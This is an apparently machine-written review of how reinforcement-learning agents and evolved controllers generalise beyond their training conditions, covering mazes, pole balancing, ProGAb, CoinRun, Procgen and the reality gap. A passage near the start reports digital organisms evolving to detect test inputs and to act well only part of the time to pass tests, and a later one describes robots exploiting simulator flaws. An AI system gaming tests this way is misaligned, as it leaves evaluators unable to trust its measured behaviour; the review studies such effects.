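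The alternation was a design mistake, but small training sets also contain patterns by chance. For example, suppose each maze has a single junction, with the exit equally likely to be on the left or the right. Going the correct way at once takes 10 steps, going the wrong way first takes 30, and stopping to look always takes 15. On new mazes, always going right averages 20 steps, so looking is better. But if the exit is on the right in four of five training mazes, always going right averages (4 × 10 + 30)/5 = 14 steps there, and the search will select it. At least four of the five exits will be on the same side in three out of eight training sets. With 50 mazes, the search would select a policy that always goes one way only if 38 or more exits were on that side, which happens for one side or the other in about one in 3,300 sets.

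More conditions cure the accidental pattern but would have done nothing for the alternating food, because every additional sequence would have alternated too.

Evolution can exploit a test even when the test's inputs have the same statistics as those in the normal environment. After Charles Ofria's digital organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they recognised his test inputs, he gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The organisms then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could replicate faster afterwards. This strategy depended on each organism being tested only once, whatever the inputs were.

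### Situations that never came up

If a car never skids on its training track, the way its controller would react to a skid has no effect on the training score. Selection therefore doesn't preserve a good reaction to skids, and mutations can degrade it. A reinforcement learning agent has no rewards from skids to learn from, so its reaction will be whatever its network happens to produce.

This problem can get worse as the policy improves, because a skilled policy stays within a narrow range of states where little goes wrong. An unskilled policy makes many kinds of mistakes and gets some practice at recovering from them. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that exploits what it knows too heavily can become so specialised in part of the environment that it performs badly in unfamiliar states.

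A policy can easily end up in situations it did not meet in training, as Hausknecht and Stone found when they made evolved agents wait for a random number of frames, up to 499, before playing. The wait changed the memorising agents' scores in every game except Pitfall, where they scored zero either way. It was also quite harmful to the agents that had evolved with random actions. Those actions came only every 200 frames, which presumably kept the agents close to their usual path and so prepared them poorly for a game that had been running for several seconds without a player.

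### When the best training policy is the wrong one to learn

Broader experience of the training conditions is not always enough to cure neglect. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which it wasn't. An agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and has to guess which of ten labels is correct. A correct guess ends the episode. A wrong guess loses one point, and the agent guesses again about the same picture, up to a limit of 20 guesses. The agent trained on 10,000 pictures, and its memory started with the result of every possible guess for each one.

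The agent, a version of DQN, learned to give one fixed answer for each picture, so on a new picture it was either right immediately or repeated the same wrong answer until time ran out. Ghosh and colleagues compared it with two alternatives. One guessed at random after a wrong first answer, and the other tried the labels in order from most to least likely. All three had the same training performance, because after enough training the first answer is correct, but the two alternatives did better on new pictures.

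Suppose that, given the training set, a new picture is 80% likely to be a shirt and 20% likely to be a coat, and that the agent guesses until it is right, up to 20 times. A policy that always answers "shirt" is wrong 20 times whenever the picture shows a coat, so it averages 4 wrong guesses. Answering "shirt" and then "coat" averages only 0.2. A policy that can't remember its earlier guesses does best by choosing at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2, so it answers "shirt" two thirds of the time and averages 0.8 wrong guesses. Always answering "shirt" does badly only because the agent has to guess again after a mistake. With a single guess, as in ordinary image classification, no policy would do better.

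Ghosh and colleagues generalise this using the distinction between a *Markov decision process* (MDP), where the current state contains everything relevant to choosing an action, and a *partially observable* one (POMDP), where some of that information is hidden. The clothing task is an ordinary MDP, since the picture determines the label. But a finite training set is compatible with many rules for labelling new pictures, and the agent lacks the information to identify the true one.

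An *epistemic POMDP* represents uncertainty about which environment the agent is in. It starts with a prior probability for each possible environment and updates it on the training conditions. Each episode then draws one environment from the updated distribution, and the agent sees the state as usual but not which environment was drawn. If the prior is correct, a policy's expected return in this POMDP equals its expected return at test time. The best policy for new conditions is therefore the best policy for a problem with hidden information, even though nothing in the real environment is hidden. In general, such a policy must use what has happened so far in the episode, and if it has no memory, it may need to act at random.

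In the clothing task, the training score doesn't distinguish the better policy from the worse one. In other tasks, the worse policy can score higher in training. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which succeeds 95% of the time in every zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. With enough training, it reads the maps of the training zoos perfectly, so using the map scores higher in training. But if it misreads more than 5% of new maps, looking through the windows would work better in new zoos. The maps show where the otters are, but the robot hasn't seen enough of them to read a new one reliably.

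A policy can be optimal in most of the environments that remain possible and still do badly on average. In one proof, an action called "switch" earns 1 per step in one environment and loses c per step in another, while "stay" always earns 0. If the bad environment has a probability of 1% and c is 199, always switching is optimal with 99% probability but earns −1 per step on average. Choosing at random loses half as much, and staying loses nothing. In a second proof, there are two equally likely environments and two ways to switch, each of which earns 1 in one environment and loses 2 in the other. A policy without memory should always stay, but staying is not optimal in either environment, so combining the best policies for each environment would never produce this policy.

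These constructions show that the problem can be arbitrarily bad, not that it usually is. Experiments with LEEP, an algorithm built by Ghosh and colleagues, give some evidence about practice. LEEP trains four policies on overlapping random selections of the training levels, penalises them for disagreeing with a combined policy, and returns the combination. It was tested on four games from Procgen, a suite that generates game levels automatically. On new levels, LEEP earned more than the standard algorithm PPO in three games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 training levels of a maze game, PPO's return on new levels fell during training until it was worse than that of the untrained, random policy. LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble without the penalty also beat PPO, though by less than LEEP did, so part of the benefit may come from combining several policies.

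### When the general solution is easier to find

The table of coloured mazes shows which policy a search selects once it has found both, but not which it finds first. Neural networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple functions before complex ones, according to *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024). If wall-following is simpler to learn than five routes, the search may well find it first, and if the search stops then, it will return a policy that generalises.

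Which solution is simpler depends partly on the number of training conditions. A list of routes gets longer with each maze, while the wall-following rule stays the same length, so the list may be simpler for five mazes. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes memorisation as the rational solution when there are too few data to justify the longer description of a more structured one.

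Adding training conditions can also make a shortcut stop working. In the maze example, suppose the search adds a sixth maze that is red like the first but has a different layout. The full lookup policy now fails in the new maze most of the time, and its training score drops to about 87%. But a mixed policy that follows the wall in red mazes and uses stored routes for the other four colours scores 98.3%, which still beats pure wall-following. Pure wall-following scores highest only when every colour appears on at least two mazes that no single route can solve. Even then, a policy might be able to tell the mazes apart by some other feature.

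When Zhang and colleagues used mazes whose rewards followed a consistent rule, agents trained on more mazes did better on new ones. All the agents earned the maximum reward of 2.1 in training. On new mazes, agents with convolutional networks averaged −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000. Agents with fully connected networks did worse at every training set size, averaging 1.6 after 1,000 mazes. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so what it learns about an object in one corner also applies elsewhere. A fully connected network has to learn about the object separately at each position.

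Capacity alone doesn't explain why convolutional networks generalised better than fully connected ones. Larger convolutional networks were better at memorising 10,000 mazes with random rewards, earning 1.6 in training against 1.3 for the fully connected networks, and they still generalised better when the rewards followed a rule. Song and colleagues found that architecture can also limit memorisation directly. They showed three convolutional networks only the level-specific part of the observation. The smallest network could memorise 30 levels but not 50, the middle one could memorise two but not five, and the largest couldn't memorise even two. The largest also generalised best of the three on CoinRun.

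None of this guarantees that the general solution will be the easiest to find. Lehman and colleagues remark that exploiting a loophole is often simpler for evolution than doing what the experimenter wanted, and the nearly empty food-and-poison networks are an example. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), agents that could see only a small patch of a randomly generated maze still had a sizeable generalisation gap after training on 20,000 mazes.

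Finding the general solution first helps only if the search also keeps it. The wall-follower scores 95%, so further search can still gain five points by storing routes. In Zhang and colleagues' rule-based mazes, an agent that has learned the rule already earns the maximum training score, so memorising would add nothing. Their test results fit this. A few agents with small training sets got worse on new mazes as training continued, but most agents with larger sets stayed stable however long they trained.

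## How badly do evolved controllers fail outside their training conditions?

Double pole balancing is a standard benchmark for evolved neural networks, and several researchers have used it to measure generalisation. A cart on a 4.8-metre track carries two hinged poles, one a metre long and the other ten centimetres. The controller pushes the cart left or right with a force of up to 10 newtons. It fails if either pole tips more than 36 degrees or the cart runs off the track. In the harder version, the controller receives the cart's position and the poles' angles but no velocities, so it has to infer from successive readings which way the poles are falling.

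Researchers usually scored every controller from a single starting state. *Neuroevolution with Analog Genetic Encoding* (Dürr, Mattiussi and Floreano, 2006) started each trial with the long pole leaning 4.5 degrees, the short pole upright and nothing moving. A trial lasted at most 1,000 time steps, or ten seconds. The fitness function gave a small weight to the time survived and a large one to how still and centred the cart and the long pole were over the last 100 steps.

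A pole-balancing controller trained from one fixed starting position can do well in training by learning to correct one particular lean. It may also cope when the cart is already rolling towards the end of the track and the pole is falling the other way, but only by luck.

### 625 other starting states

Gruau, Whitley and Pyeatt (1996), in *A Comparison between Cellular Encoding and Direct Encoding for Genetic Neural Networks*, introduced a harder test, which only the best controller of each generation takes because it lasts much longer than the fitness trial. The controller must first keep the poles up for 100,000 steps from the usual start. It then runs for 1,000 steps from each of 625 other starts, which combine five values each of the cart's position and velocity and the long pole's angle and angular velocity. The five values lie at 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95% of each variable's range. A controller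 that passes at least 200 of the 625 starts counts as a solution. These starts are shifted conditions because the search trained on one hand-picked state in which nothing moved.

NEAT, which evolves a network's wiring along with its weights, needed an average of 33,184 fitness evaluations to solve the version without velocities. Its solutions passed an average of 286 of the 625 starts, or 46%. Dürr and colleagues list averages of 289 and 300 for two other methods and got 317 with their own.

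All four averages overstate how well the controllers generalize, because the search continued until a champion passed at least 200 starts and champions that passed fewer were left out. Dürr and colleagues also found that fitness was a poor predictor of success in the harder test. Some populations with high fitness got stuck without producing a controller that could complete the 100,000-step run, while others with lower fitness soon produced good solutions. The long run begins from the training start, so some high-fitness controllers failed even from a familiar start when they had to balance for longer than in the fitness trial.

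It is less clear how bad a score of 286 is. Hadjiivanov and Blair (2020), in *Complexity-based speciation and genotype representation for neuroevolution*, argue that probably no controller could recover from some of the 625 starts. They simulated a cart that starts at rest and is pushed with full force in one direction until it reaches the end of the track. If the long pole leans 36 degrees and the cart starts more than 1.2 metres from the centre, the push can't bring the pole upright before the track ends. The closer the cart starts to the end, the smaller the lean it can correct. In some of the test's starts, the cart or the pole is also moving the wrong way.

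For a one-pole version of the test, *Evolving Genes to Balance a Pole* (2010) searched exhaustively through sequences of full-force pushes and found none that kept the pole balanced from 168 of the 625 starts, so a perfect controller would pass at most 457. That count doesn't apply to two poles, but one of the networks that Dürr and colleagues evolved passed 525 starts, so at most 100 can be impossible in their set-up. Even if all 100 are, an average of 286 is only 54% of the remaining 525. Impossible starts do make 625 a misleading denominator, but they would account for less than a third of the failures.

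Hadjiivanov and Blair designed a different test for Cortex, their own method, which groups networks into species by their number of hidden neurons. They set all velocities to zero and combined nine cart positions, up to 1.2 metres from the centre, with eleven angles of the long pole, up to 15 degrees either way. They required a controller to balance the poles for 200,000 steps from each of the 99 starts, because they considered 1,000 steps too few to demonstrate a working strategy. In all 50 runs, Cortex found a controller that passed from every start.

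Cortex kept searching until a controller passed all 99 starts, so the starts were not held out and this perfect record is not evidence of generalisation. Nobody knows how the controllers would do from other starts. Cortex's networks also received velocities, whereas NEAT's average of 286 comes from the version without them. Hadjiivanov and Blair themselves say the different test methods rule out a direct comparison.

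Two of Cortex's own experiments give a more informative comparison. When the cart always started in the middle of the track and the long pole leaned at most 6 degrees, Cortex needed 2,547 evaluations, and its solutions averaged 0.27 hidden neurons. Passing the 99 starts took about eleven times as many evaluations and four hidden neurons. The easy starts thus allow a simpler network than the wider range seems to need, and training only on easy starts creates no selection pressure for the more complex one.

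Later experiments did not use the fixed grid. *Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions* (2017) tested finished controllers in 1,000 random trials that varied the starting state and the slope and friction of the ground. *Learning and evolution* (2023) scored controllers during the search from eight starting states, either a fixed set or new random ones.

### Ten training conditions or fewer

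Robotics researchers also used very few conditions. *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics* (Pinville, Koos and colleagues, 2011) tabulated twelve papers on evolved robot controllers from 1995 to 2011. Six scored each controller in a single condition, and none used more than ten.

Eight of the twelve papers tested controllers in further conditions, but mostly to see whether they tolerated small changes, such as sensor noise or a slightly different start. Moshaiov and Zadok (2020) point out in *On the Generalization Capability of Evolved Counterpropagation Neuro-controllers for Robot Navigation* that the table lists five papers as addressing generalisation to substantially different situations, and that only three of those tested for it. In at least one of the three, the test conditions could have come up during the search. The twelve papers are a selection rather than a systematic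 survey, so the table can't show how common the practice was across the field.

Pinville and colleagues also offered a formal definition of the ideal. They divide conditions into a training set, a validation set and a test set, and call the first two together the evaluation set, E. Let G(π, S) be the total score of policy π over a set of conditions S, and |S| the number of conditions in it. A policy π is *optimally general* if it meets two requirements:

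1. G(π, E) ≥ G(π′, E) for every other policy π′
2. G(π, E) / |E| ≈ G(π, test) / |test|

The first requirement is the best possible score on the evaluation set, and the second is a generalisation gap near zero. With a small evaluation set, there may be no policy that meets both. In the five coloured mazes, the policy with stored routes meets only the first and the wall-follower meets only the second. A larger evaluation set would make this conflict rarer, but running every controller in every condition takes a lot of computing time. Pinville and colleagues designed their method, ProGAb, to reduce that time.

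### Estimating which controllers will generalise

In each generation, ProGAb runs all 200 controllers in one training condition, but only one controller on the whole validation set. It then uses a *surrogate model*, a fast approximation of a slow measurement, to estimate how the others would have done on that set.

The model compares the controllers' behaviour in the training condition. ProGAb converts everything that a robot's sensors and motors did during the run into a string of ones and zeros. The distance d between two controllers is the number of places in which their strings differ. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the controllers that have already gone through the validation set, the estimated validation score of a new controller c is

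Ĝ(c) = [Σ G(cᵢ) / d(cᵢ, c)²] / [Σ 1 / d(cᵢ, c)²],

with both sums running over the tested controllers. This is a weighted average in which similar controllers count for most. Suppose c differs in 10 places from a controller that passed 160 validation conditions, and in 20 places from another that passed 40. The weights are 1/100 and 1/400, a ratio of four to one, so the estimate is (4 × 160 + 40)/5 = 136.

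ProGAb can distinguish between controllers that reach the same training score in different ways. For example, a robot that steers by the walls and one that runs through fixed movements might both reach the goal in the training maze, but their recorded behaviour will differ. Once ProGAb has tested one controller of each kind on the validation set, it can favour others that resemble the better one. This only works if a controller's behaviour in the training condition gives some indication of how it will behave elsewhere.

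ProGAb selects controllers on three objectives: the training score, the estimated validation score, and the distance to the nearest controller already validated. It keeps the objectives separate and favours a controller if no other in the population is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. The third objective keeps the population varied. For the next validation, ProGAb looks for a controller that does well in training and behaves differently from those already validated.

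### What happened in the T-maze

In the first experiment, a two-wheeled robot waits at the bottom of a simulated T-shaped maze while it receives two letters, first A or B and then X or Y. It should turn left at the junction after A followed by X, and right after any other pair. The robot can't move until both letters are gone, so it has to remember them. A correct turn earns three points after AX and one point after each of the other three pairs, so always turning the same way earns only three of the six possible points.

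Conditions differed in the size of the maze and in the robot's starting position and angle. The validation set and the test set had 180 conditions each. Pinville and colleagues compared ProGAb with four other searches, giving each method a budget of about 3.8 million trials per run and running it 20 times:

| Method | Conditions in which each controller ran | Generations | Runs that reached 150 of 180 validation conditions |
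|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed condition | 1 | 19,000 | 0 of 20 |
| All validation conditions | 180 | 110 | 1 of 20 |
| Ten conditions, fixed for the run | 10 | 1,900 | 6 of 20 |
| Ten conditions, redrawn every generation | 10 | 1,900 | 12 of 20 |
| ProGAb | 1, plus all 180 for one controller per generation | 10,000 | 14 of 20 |

The search with one fixed condition reached the maximum training score after a median of 71,000 trials, but its best controllers succeeded in a median of only 3 of the 180 validation conditions, or less than 2%. The search had not used these conditions, and their mazes and starts varied in ways that the single training condition did not. Doubling the search from 1.9 million to 3.8 million trials did not significantly change the results for any of the five methods.

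Training on all 180 conditions did almost as badly because each generation used 36,000 trials, which left only 110 generations to find a good controller. Training on ten conditions was a better compromise. The median controller passed 80 validation conditions when the ten stayed fixed and 153 when they changed every generation, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

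ProGAb's median validation score was 170, significantly better than any of the others. Its successful runs also took fewer trials, with a median of 0.42 million against 1.21 million for the method that redrew ten conditions. But ProGAb had used the validation scores to guide its search, so its median test score of 150 out of 180, or 83%, is a fairer measure. The test set differed little from the validation set. Maze sizes and angles covered the same ranges in both, and starting positions varied less in the test set.

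Pinville and colleagues found no significant difference between ProGAb's 170 and 150 (p = 0.45), and took this as a sign that its controllers were general. That conclusion seems a little too strong, because a real drop of 11 percentage points could easily go undetected in twenty runs with widely varying results.

### A harder test with a larger arena

In the second experiment, a robot had to find four balls in an arena and carry them one at a time to a basket, scoring a point for each. This time the test conditions clearly differed from the validation conditions. The 30 validation conditions combined two starting positions with 15 ball arrangements, all with the same starting angle and an arena of size 600. The 600 test conditions used an arena of size 650, with four starting angles and ten starting positions.

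The task was hard enough that the search with a single condition produced controllers that collected all four balls in training in only 13 of 20 runs. ProGAb did significantly better than all four alternatives on the validation and test sets. Its best controllers collected a median of 2.63 balls per validation condition and 2.23 per test condition. Controllers from the search that redrew its training conditions, now four at a time, lost almost two thirds of their score, falling from 2.13 balls to 0.74.

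That fall shows how much the source of the training conditions matters. The search kept changing its conditions but always drew them from the same 30, which all had the same arena size and starting angle, so its controllers could rely on both throughout the run. The reason ProGAb's controllers coped better is less obvious, because ProGAb took its validation scores from the same 30 conditions. Its population may have contained more varied behaviour, but the other methods also rewarded diversity, so the experiment doesn't show whether that was the reason.

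### Different bodies

A controller's conditions include the body it controls. *Evolving generalist controllers to handle a wide range of morphological variations* measured the effect of changing the body in four simulated tasks. Controllers evolved on 1 to 64 bodies that differed in, for example, upper and lower leg length, and received no information about which body they had. They were then tested on the default body, a set of nearby bodies that included unseen ones, and a wider set further away. The unseen bodies were shifted conditions because they lay outside the grid of training bodies.

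The largest losses came in two walking tasks, one with a four-legged "ant" and the other with a two-legged walker called Walker2D. The scores below are rewards, so higher is better:

| Task | Training bodies | Score on the default body | Score on nearby bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1 | 1,482 | 588 |
| Ant | 64 | 562 | 1,998 |
| Walker2D | 1 | 2,420 | 312 |
| Walker2D | 64 | 843 | 930 |

Controllers evolved on a single body scored 60% less on nearby bodies in the ant task and 87% less in the Walker2D task. The drop was smaller in Bipedal Walker, another two-legged task, where training on more bodies raised the score on nearby bodies only from about 162 to 196.

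Some of this loss may be unavoidable. A gait that suits short legs can be wrong for long ones, so a controller without information about its leg length has to compromise. Consistent with this, controllers evolved on 64 bodies did much worse on the default body than the specialists. Changing the starting position is different, because one good driving controller can usually handle every start. Still, unavoidable loss can't fully explain the specialists' poor results on nearby ants, because controllers evolved on 64 bodies scored 1,998 on them.

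The set of nearby bodies grew with the training set, so the two rows for each task don't refer to exactly the same bodies. Also, when one controller could not handle all the training bodies, the method evolved more controllers for the rest. With 64 training bodies, it produced an average of 2.3 controllers for the ant and 3.1 for Walker2D, so part of the improvement may come from dividing the bodies among several controllers.

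The wider test set was the same for every controller. In single-pole CartPole, the share of bodies that controllers handled well rose from 37% with one training body to 69% with 64. In the ant task, the number of bodies handled well rose from 14 to 112. In Walker2D, it stayed below 30 regardless of the number of training bodies. All these networks were small, with one hidden layer of 10 or 20 neurons, so the exact losses may not carry over to larger controllers.

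### Different walls

Moshaiov and Zadok evolved controllers for a simulated wheeled robot in a maze with 13 targets and four starting points. They then tested the controllers on the same robot in a second maze with different walls, a new start and a single distant target. They describe the second maze as drastically different from the first.

The study compared two types of network. The ordinary feed-forward type turns sensor readings directly into wheel speeds. The *counterpropagation* type first assigns the readings to one of nine clusters, which might correspond to situations such as a narrow corridor or a left turn, and then looks up the wheel speeds for that cluster. In the training maze, the counterpropagation networks had a median score of 2.1 for reaching targets, against 1.8 for the feed-forward networks. In the new maze, none of the feed-forward networks trained to reach targets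 reached them, while a substantial number of the counterpropagation networks did.

The controllers' performance thus differed modestly in training but completely in the test. Moshaiov and Zadok attribute the test result to the clusters, which they argue let a robot recognise a familiar type of situation even when the walls are in new places. This is plausible, but they used only one test maze, with one start and one target, so a single awkward corner might have stopped all the feed-forward networks. The experiment shows that a controller can do reasonably well in its training maze and fail in another, but estimating how often that happens would require many more test mazes.

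### From the simulator to a physical robot

The shift is more extreme when a controller evolves in a simulator and then has to drive a physical robot. Moshaiov and Zadok recount an early analysis by Nick Jakobi, who observed that a simulator models only some features of the world and models those inaccurately. Roboticists call the resulting difference between simulated and real performance the *reality gap*.

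Evolution can come to depend on a simulator's errors. Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag (2003) found this in *Evolving Symbolic Controllers* when they evolved a simulated robot to avoid obstacles. The fitness function rewarded forward or backward speed and penalised turning, and a trial ended when the robot hit something. In one set-up, the controller chose between moving forward, moving backward, turning left and turning right. Half of the runs produced a robot that switched rapidly between forward and backward at full speed, which earned an optimal score without taking it near a wall.

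The trick worked because the simulator had no inertia, so the robot could reverse instantly. A real robot would have to slow down and speed up again at every switch, and would score lower. The fitness function was also partly responsible, because it counted shaking on the spot as fast movement. Godzik and colleagues fixed this by rewarding only forward motion, and planned to add inertia to the simulator to prevent this problem and possibly many others. They measured how often evolution exploited the flaw, but not how much performance a physical robot would have lost.

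As with Karl Sims's falling creatures, more simulated tests of the same kind would not have revealed the problem. Each fitness evaluation already used ten random starts, and inertia was missing from all of them.

Trials on a physical robot can expose such a dependence, but they are too slow to run for every candidate. ProGAb grew out of an attempt to solve this problem. Pinville and colleagues describe how three of the four of them had earlier used a surrogate model to estimate how well controllers would transfer to a real robot. The search tested a few controllers on the robot and used the results to steer the rest of the population away from behaviour that worked only in simulation.

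## How large is the gap in reinforcement learning, and how many conditions close it?

When a game generates its own levels, researchers can train an agent on any number of them and still have fresh ones for testing. Karl Cobbe and four colleagues at OpenAI built such a game, CoinRun, for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right. Obstacles, some of which move, kill it on contact. The coin is the only reward, so an agent's score is the percentage of levels in which it gets the coin.

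The experiment compared nine agents. Eight trained on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, while the ninth got a new level in every episode, about two million in all. Each agent trained for 256 million time steps with PPO and then played 10,000 episodes on new levels from the same generator, without any further learning. The researchers ran everything five times with new training sets, and used two networks, a small one with three convolutional layers and a deeper one:

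| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

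With 100 training levels, an agent played each one about 20,000 times, and both the small network and the deeper one had a gap of about 33 points. The small network's gap was still 12 points at 4,000 levels and just under 2 at 16,000, while the deeper network's gap was already below 2 points at 4,000. The researchers report substantial overfitting below 4,000 levels and a noticeable gap even at 16,000, which describes the small network.

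The small network's gap shrank partly because its training score fell. As the number of training levels increased from 100 to 8,000, its score on new levels rose by 17 points. Its training score dropped by 11, presumably because it couldn't memorise thousands of levels. After training on 16,000 levels, its gap was only 1.7 points, but it solved fewer new levels than the deeper network did after training on 2,000.

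*On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) gives a limit on the error due to chance in the choice of levels, for a policy fixed before any levels are drawn. The limit matches Gallego's formula with no feedback (k = 0). If each CoinRun level counts as one sample, the error stays within 14 points for 100 levels, 6 for 500 and 2 for 4,000, with a probability of at least 95%. The deeper network's gaps were 33, 19 and 2 points. At 100 and 500 levels, the gaps are two to three times the limit, so most of the gap must come from training fitting the policy to those particular levels.

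(Wang and colleagues would not count this as sampling error. They class CoinRun's gap as mostly "external error", their term for a change of distribution, because the agent trains on a few levels and then faces all of them. The difference is whether one treats the levels or the episodes as the samples.)

### Regularisation and randomness

Cobbe's experiments also tested four kinds of *regularisation*, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. These tests all used 500 training levels and the deeper network. The first method penalised large weights, and the second, dropout, switched off random parts of the network during training. The third covered random rectangles of the screen with random colours, and the fourth, batch normalisation, rescaled the signals in each layer. All four helped, though dropout helped less than the weight penalty. Combining the three methods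 other than dropout worked only slightly better than the best of them alone, which suggests that they address much the same problem.

Randomness in the agent's actions helped more than any of these. Replacing some actions with random ones worked about as well as giving the agent a bonus for varying its actions. The comparison isn't entirely even, because these agents learned more slowly and trained for twice as long. In the grid mazes of Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, by contrast, sticky actions barely disturbed agents that had memorised the location of every reward. CoinRun requires well-timed jumps over moving obstacles, so an unexpected action may be more likely to spoil a memorised route there.

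### Harder games

Closing the gap took more levels in two harder games than in CoinRun. In RandomMazes, the agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it, in mazes up to 25 cells wide. After training on 1,000 mazes, it solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones. With 16,000 training mazes, it solved 99% and 87%, and the gap disappeared only at 128,000 mazes.

In CoinRun-Platforms, coins lie scattered across a larger level, and the agent earns one point for each coin and nine more for collecting them all. Agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 points on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. With 6,400 training levels, the gap nearly closed, with averages of 11.7 and 11.4. More levels can still improve the policy after that point, since with unlimited levels the averages rose to 16.0 and 15.9. The researchers think that a larger set works as a curriculum, in which skills learned on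 easy levels help the agent with hard ones.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse et al., 2019) extended the experiment to the 16 games of Procgen, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and 200 million steps of training per agent. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. That is far fewer than in RandomMazes, but Procgen's own maze game normally shows the agent the whole maze, so the agent doesn't have to remember where it has been. In some games the gap was small only because the agents played badly on all levels, including the training levels.

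In another Procgen experiment, agents always played the levels in the same order. Completing a level moved the agent to the next one, and failing ended the episode. This resembles training on an ordinary Atari game, which always starts the same way. Agents became competent on the first several levels of most games but rarely got past the twentieth. When Cobbe and colleagues then shuffled the levels, the test showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

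Too few conditions can also stop an agent from learning anything. For each of eight of the games, Cobbe and colleagues picked one difficult level where random play almost never earns a reward. PPO scored zero after training on that level alone for 200 million steps, although it could make progress in the same games when it trained on many levels. Because the levels were chosen for their difficulty, the result doesn't show what would happen on a typical one. But a varied set will usually include some levels easy enough for the agent to start learning.

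### Five starting points or ten thousand pictures

Not every task needs thousands of conditions. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, studied simulated control tasks in which a random seed determines the starting state and, in some tasks, the position of a goal. They varied the number of training seeds and always tested on 100 others. In Thrower, an arm has to throw a ball into a box whose position depends on the seed. The average reward on the test seeds was as follows, with values closer to zero being better:

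| Training seeds | Average reward on test seeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | −101.1 |
| 2 | −74.6 |
| 5 | −52.8 |
| 10 | −53.7 |
| 100 | −49.7 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the first five seeds. When the box moves a little, the right throw presumably changes only a little, so a controller trained on five positions can also handle those between them.

The researchers then made the task harder by placing five boxes at random and telling the controller which one to aim for. Even training on 100 seeds left a gap between training and test performance. When trained on a single seed, the controller first improved slightly on the test seeds and then got worse as training continued.

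Overfitting also depended on the form of the observations. In CartPole, agents that received the positions and speeds as four numbers showed no overfitting, while agents that received images of the cart clearly overfitted. Tasks that used photographs and handwriting needed the most training conditions. In one, the agent uncovered a hidden picture of a digit bit by bit and had to identify the digit. After training on 10,000 pictures, it still did worse on new pictures than on those it had trained on.

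These comparisons suggest that the number of conditions needed depends on how much varies between them and how easily a policy can tell them apart by irrelevant details. The position of a box is one simple quantity, so a few examples cover it fairly well. An image of a level contains thousands of pixels, many of which may identify the level without helping the agent play it. The number of conditions that is enough for one task can therefore be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more for another.

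The Thrower controllers also faced a mild shift. Multiplying the starting state by 20 hardly affected them. Those trained on 100 seeds averaged −50.3, and those trained on one seed averaged −101.1. Multiplying it by 100 lowered each group's average by about nine points. In this task, training on too few seeds lowered scores far more than the shift did.

### When the physics changes

In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) found that shifts did much more harm. They trained controllers in noise-free simulators and tested them with noisy sensors, noisy motors, or changes in properties such as the robot's mass and ground friction. For Walker2D, controllers trained with PPO averaged a return of 3,724 without noise and 938 with strong sensor noise.

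Some of that loss is unavoidable, since no controller can walk as well with unreliable sensors. But controllers trained with weaker sensor noise averaged 1,304 in the same test, and when tested without noise they did almost as well as the original controllers. So training with some noise could have made the original controllers more robust with little loss of performance in noise-free conditions.

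Zhao and colleagues also asked whether training return is a good basis for choosing an algorithm. They compared seven variants of PPO in five tasks, with four kinds of noise or change in each. In 18 of the 20 combinations, the variants with higher training returns tended to be less robust. Across all 20, the correlation between training return and robustness ranged from −0.95 to 0.32.

A correlation across seven variants is weak evidence by itself, and only three of the 20 correlations would pass a conventional significance test. The 20 are also not independent, because they compare the same variants repeatedly. Still, a researcher who picked the variant with the best training return would often have picked one of the least robust. The negative correlations don't show that training harder makes a given controller less robust, because some variants were modifications intended to improve robustness,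 which could easily lower the training return.

Smaller networks often did better in these tests, whereas larger ones did better in CoinRun and Procgen. The two findings don't necessarily conflict. The game agents had to interpret images and faced new levels from the same generator, while the walking controllers received a short list of measurements and faced noise or altered physics. A large network may be necessary to recognise obstacles on a screen, but it may also allow a walking controller to become tuned to one exact body.

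### Language models and checkable instructions

Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model answers a prompt and a program checks the answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a maths problem. GRPO, a common algorithm, samples several answers to the same prompt and makes the better-than-average ones more likely. Each prompt and its checker together form one training condition.

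IFEval, a popular test of whether models follow precise instructions, has only 25 types of constraint, such as a maximum number of sentences or a required keyword. Developers can train on these types, and some generate practice prompts directly from IFEval's list. Even some small language models, with two billion parameters, score above 80%.

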